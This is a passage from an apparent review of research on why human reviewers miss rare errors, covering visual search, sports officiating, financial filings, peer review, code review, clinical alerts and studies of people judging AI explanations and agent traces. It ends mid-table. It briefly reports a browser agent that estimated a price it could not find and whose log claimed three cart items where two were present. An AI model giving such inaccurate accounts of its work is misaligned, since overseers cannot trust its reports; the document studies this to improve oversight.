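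Evidence on where people look is more useful than their answers alone. Eye-tracking studies described in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found that people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them, and are more likely to dismiss a rare target than a common one when they do look at it. People also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. Rarity therefore makes people both stop searching sooner and become less willing to answer "present". The second effect, a shifted criterion, accounts better for the average pattern of errors, at least in small displays that people can take in within seconds.

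Dewis and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people's minds wander when they rarely find anything. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, the rarity of targets explained little more once mind wandering was taken into account.

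However, the best-fitting statistical model for missed targets had no link from rarity to either accuracy or mind wandering, so it can't explain why people missed rare targets more often. The team concludes that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Mind wandering could also be a form of chosen inattention, since people may let their thoughts drift because there is so little to find. An experiment could test this by raising the reward for finding a rare target and checking whether people's minds wander less.

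Habit may also contribute, because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times can press it before they have finished deciding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that this kind of bias explains the effect in some circumstances. Reviewers who click "approve" on nearly every AI output could develop the same habit.

### Feedback, pay and bursts of targets

Telling people after each image whether they were right strengthens the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues suggest that the feedback mostly confirms correct "absent" answers, so people learn how rare targets are. But in some related tasks, people who categorize single items without feedback start counting borderline cases as targets when clear ones become scarce. A reviewer who never hears about mistakes might likewise become stricter as the AI improves, which the rational inattention model doesn't predict.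 In visual search, however, withholding feedback usually weakens or removes the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection. It alternated short bursts, in which targets were common and people got feedback, with long stretches without feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they made people think targets were more common. False feedback that exaggerates people's misses works in a similar way, and in one mammography task it made people too ready to report cancer.

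*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* instead spread known targets through the session and gave feedback after each one. This also reduced misses, but the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared among the known ones. That dependence supports the earlier worry that planted faults make reviewers alert only to faults of the same kind.

Paying more for rare targets helps people find them. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger influence. This fits the slow response to pay in the ball experiments.

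Changing the question people answer may reduce missed targets more than changing their pay. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 adults, in which people had to pick the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not the target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. People who must always pick an item can't answer "absent" out of habit or stop before looking at anything. Similarly, reviewers could be asked to name the weakest assumption in every report before approving it.

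### From pictures to arguments

These experiments give causal evidence that people look more carefully when accuracy is rewarded and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Field data can seldom provide such evidence, because the stakes, the fault rate and the difficulty of the work tend to change together. The low-prevalence effect also appears with letters, luggage and mammograms, so it probably isn't specific to one kind of image.

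Reading a forty-page argument differs from all of these tasks in ways that affect the result. A searcher can see the whole display at once and usually knows what a target looks like. The 0.4% growth rate in the water report looks like any other number, and the engineer can recognise it as a fault only by comparing it with the planners' forecast, which isn't on the page. Finding the fault therefore takes knowledge of the forecast as well as attention.

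Early stopping is also likely to cause a larger share of the misses in long documents than in these pictures. Checking a display of 16 letters takes seconds, so people lose little by finishing the search, and their criterion matters most. The engineer, with ten minutes for forty pages, may well stop long before page 23. Remedies that work on the criterion, such as bursts of common targets, may therefore help less with long documents.

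Unlike a suitcase, a report also gives reasons for its conclusion, and each page that makes sense may lead the engineer to think the rest needs less checking. The ball experiments exclude this effect by design, because participants know the odds in advance and see no arguments on the screen.

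## What professional reviewers miss: field evidence

Umpires, investors, patent examiners and programmers check things for a living, and some are very well paid for it. Studies of their decisions can test whether the laboratory patterns hold for experienced reviewers and for long documents. Each study relies on a feature of the work that changes one factor while leaving most others the same.

### The importance of a call in baseball

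The home-plate umpire in Major League Baseball decides about 120 times a game whether a pitch the batter didn't swing at went through the strike zone, an area above home plate. Cameras record the ball's path, so researchers can tell which calls were right. *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues, 2021) examines more than three million calls by 127 umpires, who got 84% of them right.

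The researchers measured the stakes of each call by how much it would change the home team's chance of winning, which they estimated by simulating five million games. The average call changes that chance by 1.4 percentage points, and the most important 1% of calls change it by at least 8 points. The researchers compared calls within the same game, which holds the umpire, the teams and the weather constant.

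Umpires were about 0.5 percentage points more accurate on a pitch with average stakes than on one with no stakes. The relationship is roughly linear, so the gain would be about 3 percentage points when a call changes the chance of winning by 8 percentage points. Umpires therefore did respond to stakes, but only slightly, much as participants in the ball-counting experiments responded weakly to pay.

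Accuracy also depended on the importance of earlier and later calls in the same half-inning (one team's turn at bat). When earlier calls had been important, umpires were slightly less accurate, by about 0.2 points at the average level of importance. This effect disappeared after the two-minute break between half-innings. When umpires could expect important calls later in the half-inning, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points at the average level of expected importance.

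The effect of earlier calls looks like tiredness. In the version published in 2025, Archsmith and colleagues accept that it fits either a limited budget of attention or *ego depletion*, a psychological theory in which making decisions wears people out. The effect of later calls is better evidence that umpires choose where to direct their attention, because calls they haven't made yet can't have tired them. Both tiredness and choice seem to play a part. By the ninth and last regular inning, the response to stakes had shrunk to about 30% of its size in the third, perhaps because umpires tire in a way that short breaks don't relieve.

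The evidence has a weakness, though, because pitchers also respond to the score and the runners' positions, which determine the stakes. If they throw fewer borderline pitches at critical moments, the umpire's job gets easier and accuracy rises without any extra attention. The results barely change when Archsmith and colleagues control for each pitch's speed, spin and type. But the controls they list for that check don't include how close the ball came to the edge of the strike zone, where umpires make their mistakes.

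Bhattacharya and Howard's *Rational Inattention in the Infield* studies how baseball pitchers choose between a fastball and other pitches. The better choice depends on a complicated game situation. In a given situation, one kind of pitch often does better than the other. This wouldn't happen if pitchers and batters took full account of the situation, because each side would adjust to the other. The gap closes when the stakes are high. Pitchers also respond more to the gap when attention probably takes them less effort, for instance on teams that emphasise data analysis.

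Random mistakes could produce much of this, but they would not necessarily make the two kinds of pitch do about equally well on average across all situations, as the study also found. Rational inattention requires that result, because a pitcher who could gain by always throwing fastballs would do so without thinking about the situation at all. Bhattacharya and Howard estimate that pitchers spend attention worth about $233 per pitch, and that taking full account of the situation would cost the equivalent of $9,755. Both estimates depend on using Shannon's cost function and valuing a win at $10 million. Lack of skill explains the results poorly, because these are highly trained professionals who choose better when it matters more. However, pitchers are choosing their own actions, not checking someone else's work, so the study supports the theory of attention without measuring how often reviewers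 miss faults.

### When a machine can overrule the official

In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. When a player did, a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed on a stadium screen where the ball had landed, and a wrong call was reversed in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 matches from before the change with 589 from after it. Hawk-Eye had recorded the bounces in both periods, with an average error of 3.6 mm, so the researchers could check the officials' first calls whether or not a player challenged them.

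Officials started calling more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

Almog and colleagues trace this to what happens after a reversal. Reversing a wrong "in" call normally settles the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that ruling too. This made a wrong "out" call more unpleasant to have exposed. A leading official from the time told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

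The same pattern appeared within matches. After officials were publicly overruled, their later close calls shifted away from the kind of mistake they had just made, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

In the reviewer model, the relative severity of the two errors changed, and so did the officials' criterion, which requires no extra attention. The evidence that officials also looked harder is weaker. Among all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from about 14%, which could be chance. The fall was 2.3 points for ordinary shots, a borderline result, and zero for serves, which travel almost twice as fast. Extra care may help more on slower balls. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points. At that speed and distance, eyesight probably limits accuracy more than effort does.

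The comparison wasn't randomised. When the researchers used only tournaments they observed both before and after the change, the shift towards "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. There was no sign that officials became careless because the machine would catch their mistakes.

The shift affects whether such a system is worth buying. If both errors do equal harm and correcting them is free, the system is worth about 32% more than it would be if officials kept making the same calls. If a wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the shift makes the system worth less.

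### Changed wording in company filings

Unlike a tennis official, who sees every ball, an investor with a company's annual report may never see the sentence that matters. The annual reports that American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (10-Ks) averaged about 44,000 words between 1995 and 2014, and their average length grew roughly sixfold over that period.

Much of the text in a company's filings repeats last year's, so a change can be informative. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) measured how similar each annual and quarterly filing was to the one from the same period a year earlier. Buying shares in the fifth of companies that had changed their wording least, and betting against the fifth that had changed it most, returned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, weighted by company size and adjusted for standard risks. The abstract of the version published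 in 2020 gives a figure of 1.88% a month, which comes from changes to the section on risk factors alone.

One of their examples is Baxter, a maker of medical products. In its report for 2008, Baxter said "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump were possible. In the report for 2009, filed in February 2010, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentioned the pump almost three times as often. The share price didn't react. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The price fell more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

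The wider data show the same delay. Share prices did not move noticeably when companies filed reports with heavily changed wording, but drifted over the following months, mostly downwards, because 86% of the changes were negative in tone.

Two comparisons suggest that investors hadn't noticed the changes. Using the regulator's download records, Cohen and colleagues found that the later drift was weaker when more readers had downloaded both the current filing and the previous year's, though this was statistically significant for only two of their four measures of similarity. The drift was also concentrated in the two thirds of filings whose text made no explicit comparisons, such as "compared to last year". Financial tables almost always print last year's figures beside this year's, but the text usually doesn't include the earlier wording, so readers have to find the old version and compare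 it themselves. Neighbourhood-based costs predict this pattern.

Investors must have chosen to read other things, since fatigue doesn't explain a delay of several months and anyone with a word processor can find the changes in seconds. They probably chose badly. On a portfolio of $100 million, the returns above would be worth $4 million to $7 million a year before trading costs, enough to pay for a lot of reading. More likely, investors underestimated how much the wording revealed, and a reader who never compares two filings gets no evidence that the comparison is useful.

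Publishing the result should have corrected that belief, but when Nguyen and Shim (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, repeated the test on the 1,000 largest American companies, they found a larger effect in 2015–2025 than before. They work for Research Affiliates, an investment firm with an interest in such strategies, so the result deserves some caution. They suggest that the effect persists because it is too slow for fast traders and too subtle for most others. They also propose that investors are being compensated for uncertainty, but that explanation predicts an immediate fall in price followed by higher returns, and the data show neither.

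### Errors planted in manuscripts

The *BMJ*, a medical journal, counted its peer reviewers' misses directly, whereas investors' misses have to be inferred from prices. The journal added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers on clinical trials and sent them to its reviewers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers took part. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper and found, on average, between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors. They therefore missed about two thirds or more of the major errors.

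That number overstates how often a bad paper would get through. A reviewer who finds two fatal errors can recommend rejection and has little reason to list the other seven. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of spotting each error, only about 5% would miss all nine. The true share was probably higher, because reviewers' scores varied more than independent chances would produce. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that some reviewers found no errors in several studies of this kind.

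Lack of skill is a more plausible explanation for missed flaws here than in baseball, since spotting a flaw in a trial's design takes training. But *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials of reviewer training, with 616 reviewers, and found no improvement in the quality of their reports, although the estimate is imprecise. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper with or without training.

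Telling reviewers where to look seems to do more. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial each checked one manuscript with an online tool that took them through what a report should contain. They correctly judged 6.4 of nine items on average, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual reviewers. The comparison favors the novices, who had completed an online course and were prompted on exactly the items being scored, while the usual reviewers could write about whatever they thought important. Still, the novices could find problems that experienced reviewers had left unmentioned, so many of those omissions must reflect where the reviewers looked or what they thought worth reporting.

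### Less time for each patent

Patent examiners in the United States spend an average of 19 hours on an application. With each step up in pay, the patent office cuts the time it allows by 10% to 15%, so examiners at the top level get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, which rules out lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners as an explanation. After a promotion, the same examiner reviewed applications less thoroughly and granted more of them.

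Frakes and Wasserman explain that the patent office presumes an application to be valid, so the examiner has to find a reason to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time therefore grants the patent, which explains the direction of the change. Similarly, the reviewer in the search model approves an output after finding nothing.

If lack of skill were the cause, we would expect the opposite pattern, because promoted examiners have more experience. Chosen inattention is only part of the explanation, since the office sets the hours and the examiner chooses how to use them. Some of the extra patents may have deserved approval, so the higher grant rate can't be read as a higher miss rate. Promotion may also bring other changes, such as less supervision. Given the drop in scrutiny, some of the extra grants were probably mistakes, but the study couldn't count them because it had no independent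 verdict on each patent.

### The last file in a code review

Programmers usually review a colleague's changes in a *pull request*, a bundle of edited files that most tools list alphabetically. Because this order is unrelated to importance, researchers can use it to test whether a file's position affects its review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. They then ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed five short files containing two bugs. One bug, chosen at random, was in the first file and the other was in the last.

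| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule that leaves out one group of customers | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference is statistically significant only for the first bug. To see that bug, a reviewer has to compare the code with the comment above it, which describes the correct rule. The second bug, a missing command, stands out more because the neighbouring cases all have one. Position may matter more for faults that take more work to recognise, but two bugs are too few to establish this.

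Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. The files had only about 50 lines each, so fatigue that builds up over hours can't be the cause, and random assignment rules out differences in skill. People seem to have eased off as they went down the list, whether by choice or by habit. They were largely unaware of this, as about three quarters said the bug's position had made no difference to whether they found it. Reviewers who don't notice the effect won't think of starting from the bottom of the list.

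Each file gets less attention in a larger pull request. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests in *Does Order Matter?* and found that each additional file lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. Going from five files to ten would cut the odds by more than a third. This gradual decline fits the search model if reviewers differ in patience.

It is less clear how many more bugs get through. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as buggy if programmers later changed it while fixing a bug. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were buggy, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The difference is small, and the measure is crude because it counts more than half of all files as buggy. Files late in the alphabet may also differ in other ways. Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate, with higher rates for both smaller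 and larger ones, which a simple effect of length would not predict. Files that drew more comments were no less likely to need a fix later. This doesn't mean the comments were useless, because reviewers may comment most on the files that are hardest to get right.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn of an interaction or a missing test. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, a problem hospitals call *alert fatigue*. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used electronic health records to test two possible causes. One was overload from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones. The other was habituation, or desensitisation to repeated alerts.

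Clinicians accepted a smaller share of alerts as they received more of them, especially when many were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced alerts did not decline over time, as it should have if exposure alone wore clinicians down. These results fit chosen inattention better than habituation, since a repeated alert seldom contains new information and a doctor who ignores it saves effort at little risk. The researchers measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether accepting them would have helped patients, so the results don't show whether the clinicians chose correctly.

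Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described their own behaviour in similar terms. They said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal", but the alert was about something else. Some reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Ignoring these alerts takes almost no effort, but it would also cause staff to miss the rare useful alert from the same system.

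## Experiments on the length of AI answers and explanations

A hospital alert is a line or two long, but a language model often adds a paragraph of reasons to its answer. The extra text could help a reviewer notice a mistake. It could also make the answer more convincing, so that the reviewer accepts more answers, both right and wrong.

To separate these effects, researchers have to measure people's willingness to accept an answer independently of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called *discrimination*, and it is the same as sensitivity in the visual search experiments.

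Suppose a reviewer reads five short answers and estimates the chance that each is right. The three right answers get 85%, 80% and 60%, and the two wrong ones get 70% and 55%. The reviewer accepts anything above 75%, so two right answers and no wrong ones are accepted. The AI then gives longer versions of the same answers, and every estimate rises by 10 percentage points. The reviewer now also accepts the wrong answer that rose from 70% to 80%. But the order of the estimates hasn't changed, so the reviewer is as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as before.

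A common measure of discrimination is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. The example has six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer gets the higher estimate in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83 at both lengths.

### More words, more confidence

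Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 179 people to judge answers from three language models, with 40 questions per person. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics, and others were trivia. The explanations came in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"). The shortest versions gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words. Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115.

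People's confidence in the answers rose with each step up in length, but they did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC, a measure of this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. People this close to guessing can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so length could do little to worsen their judgment. The result therefore doesn't rule out that length would harm an expert's judgment. Participants also received a fixed payment, which gave them little reason to read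 closely.

The models' explanations omitted useful information about whether the answers were correct. The probability that a model assigned internally to its own answer separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people reading the model's ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people made this distinction better, and accurately stated uncertainty helped them more than another eighty words of explanation.

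### With an explanation or without one

Many more experiments compare an explanation with none. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI called Theta, which the researchers had made up, gave either a bare answer or an answer with a paragraph of explanation. These are the results when Theta cited no sources:

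| | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 22% |
| Answer with explanation | 78% | 17% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so the clear effect is that explanations made people more willing to accept answers in general. If people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones changed at all, it improved slightly, since accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers rose from about 45% to 48%. Both figures are below 50% because the team had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, and the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones.

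The explanations ran to as many as 180 words, which would take most people about 45 seconds to read. But participants spent only 2 seconds longer on right answers that came with an explanation and 10 seconds longer on wrong ones, and the effect on time wasn't significant. They must have skimmed the explanation or let it replace some of their own thinking. The share who were likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% when the answer was right, and by nearly as much when it was wrong. This resembles the model of weak explanations in *Beyond the Black Box*, where reviewers learn a little from the explanation and check less as a result.

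How persuasive an explanation is seems to matter little. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026), people saw AI predictions with written explanations of varying persuasiveness. None of the versions meaningfully changed accuracy compared with the prediction alone, although there was evidence that explanations made people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

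### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

Screening proposals is closer to a reviewer's ordinary work than answering trivia. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. In it, 228 people, 72 of them experts, were asked to pass or fail 48 real entries to a health equity competition. Some screeners had no AI help, while others saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, either alone or with a written rationale.

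The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which screeners could judge from facts. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were influenced as much as everyone else.

The rationales led people to follow the AI more often, but they don't seem to have led to better decisions. In a further paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it, and that rationales did not improve decisions further. The abstract for a November 2026 talk on the experiment, published by the research group TECHNIS, reports that, when decisions were compared with those of independent experts, bare recommendations improved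 on unaided screening but recommendations with rationales did not. The two accounts disagree about whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI help, but in neither is it better than a bare recommendation.

Much of the harm came from screeners rejecting good proposals, because they were especially likely to follow the AI's advice to reject. Rejecting a good proposal on bad advice counts as a miss here, because the output under review is the AI's recommendation and the screener failed to catch its error. Screeners are also unlikely to discover these mistakes, since a rejected proposal has little chance to succeed.

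The researchers think the rationales replaced independent checking. They tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode it more often, particularly when they had a rationale to read. That is suggestive, but screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with the AI would have had more reason to look for grounds to overrule it.

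### Explanations that people can check

Some experiments find that people catch more errors when the AI writes more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. Adding an explanation written by a language model made them much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. These figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

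*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compared no explanation, a partial one and a full one in two experiments. In one, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts with AI suggestions. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and full explanations made them even less likely to do so.

The results may differ because people could check these explanations for themselves. An LSAT question contains the facts needed to answer it, and a reader can compare a claim about grammar with the sentence it describes. Someone who doesn't know how much water lungs contain can't check a paragraph about lungs this way. This is only a guess, since the experiments differ in other ways too, but it agrees with the cost-benefit view of overreliance in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* On that view, people accept fewer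 wrong answers when engaging with an explanation takes less effort or brings more benefit.

In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. A bare answer would have given people no contradiction to notice, but they still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

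Adding three links to an answer with no explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%, although people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. With both links and an explanation, people accepted 77% of wrong answers.

### Reading evidence and hearing it

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) found that longer explanations did better than shorter ones on a screen but worse through a loudspeaker. People accepted or rejected answers from a question-answering system that was right half the time, gaining 15 cents for accepting a right answer and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The explanation was either one sentence from Wikipedia or the whole paragraph that contained it. Each of the four groups below had 75 people.

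| | Accuracy with one sentence | Accuracy with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Read on a screen | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Heard | 75.6% | 70.4% |

The paragraph's advantage for readers could be due to chance, but its disadvantage for listeners is statistically significant. Listeners who got only the answer and the system's confidence in it scored 68.1%, so adding the spoken paragraph helped little. People who read either kind of explanation were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted more right answers than listeners who got only the answer and confidence figure, and they accepted 30% to 32% of wrong answers, compared with 40% for those listeners.

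These explanations were quotations from a source rather than text the system had written to defend its answer, so they could show that the answer was wrong. For example, the system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams, but the quoted evidence gave 30 as the total for the National League and the American League, "with 15 teams in each league". Many people still accepted the answer. The researchers had removed questions where the answer was right but the evidence didn't support it, which probably made the explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

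In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether difficult claims were true. Some participants read a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. Others read ten Wikipedia passages, totaling nearly 1,900 words, and saw no verdict.

| | No help | ChatGPT explanation | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 59% | 74% | 73% |
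| Accuracy on claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 87% | 79% |
| Accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 35% | 54% |
| Minutes per claim | not given | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The passages took two and a half times as long to read and produced about the same overall accuracy, but people who read them were misled far less often when ChatGPT was wrong. With only 16 people per group, the figures are uncertain. Taken at face value, they imply that explanations produce more correct verdicts than passages if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, as in the earlier worked example, explanations do less harm than passages only if the AI is right more than about 96% of the time. Both calculations assume that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers however accurate the AI was.

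### Arguing both sides

Adding arguments against an AI's answer also makes its explanation longer. Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. People were misled less often than with a one-sided explanation, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the idea on people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates judged whether answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some saw a *reasoning trace*, the long working text a model writes before its answer, and others saw a summary of it.

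| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

In an experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. The researchers conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the full trace widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers just as much. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Even the two-sided format's advantage on wrong answers is uncertain, because each group had 25 people who judged eight answers each. People judged correctly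 60% of the time with the best formats and 54% of the time with the bare answer, a difference that could easily be chance.

People unexpectedly judged answers more accurately when they found the full trace unhelpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They found 44% of the traces unhelpful, and in those cases they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. A muddled trace may be a useful sign that the model had difficulty with the question. Unhelpful summaries didn't lead to the same improvement, perhaps because summarising removes the signs of confusion.

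### Comparison with the predictions for padding

Few of these experiments varied length while keeping content the same. The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment gave more reasons than the short ones, and González and colleagues' paragraphs contained more evidence than their sentences. These two experiments tested the effect of adding content, but the predictions about padding concern an AI that uses more words to say the same thing. The irrelevant words in Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' age-guessing experiment were closer to padding.

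If attention has Shannon's cost and reviewers know the fault rate, padding should affect neither their willingness to accept answers nor their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers raised willingness and left discrimination about the same. Shannon's model predicts this if people take length as a sign of care, because only their criterion for accepting an answer should then shift. The researchers showed each question about equally often at every length, so length wasn't a sign of anything in this experiment, but participants had no way of knowing that.

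The results for spoken explanations are harder to reconcile with Shannon's cost. The paragraph contained the same sentence that the other listeners heard, plus more of the article. Someone who could ignore the extra text without effort should have done at least as well with the paragraph, but accuracy fell by 5 points. A search cost explains this better, because listeners have to sit through every word, while readers can skip ahead and were not measurably harmed by the longer text. Poor memory for speech may also explain the drop.

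The search model doesn't explain the effect of explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In that model, a reviewer who gives up on a long output approves it unread, so acceptance should rise for faulty outputs but not for sound ones, which the reviewer would have approved anyway. In the experiment, acceptance of right answers rose at least as much as acceptance of wrong ones. The explanations were also only a paragraph long, which few people would find too long to be worth reading. To test the prediction that reviewers stop reading beyond a certain length, researchers need to use material more like the forty-page water report, plant a fault in it, and add pages that have no bearing on the fault.

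## Experiments on the structure of outputs and on help for reviewers

An AI agent's record of its work, called an *agent trace*, lists what the agent did and why, usually with screenshots. It is much longer than the explanations in most of these experiments, and closer in length to the forty-page water report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft, with 12 people in each, that tested whether a different layout helps people catch an agent's mistakes.

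### Reading everything the agent did

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or start again. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza produced a wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

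The most common problem in the aquarium task, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed the mistake but couldn't correct it, and their wrong answers are among the ten failures.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed unlikely. This catches an absurd price but misses a wrong estimate that seems plausible. Reading the text closely wouldn't always have helped. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

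### Three shorter versions

For the next study, the researchers wrote summaries of finished tasks by hand, using three designs. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined words that opened the relevant screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions (for example, that the family would bring no guests). People could also open the full trace.

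| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
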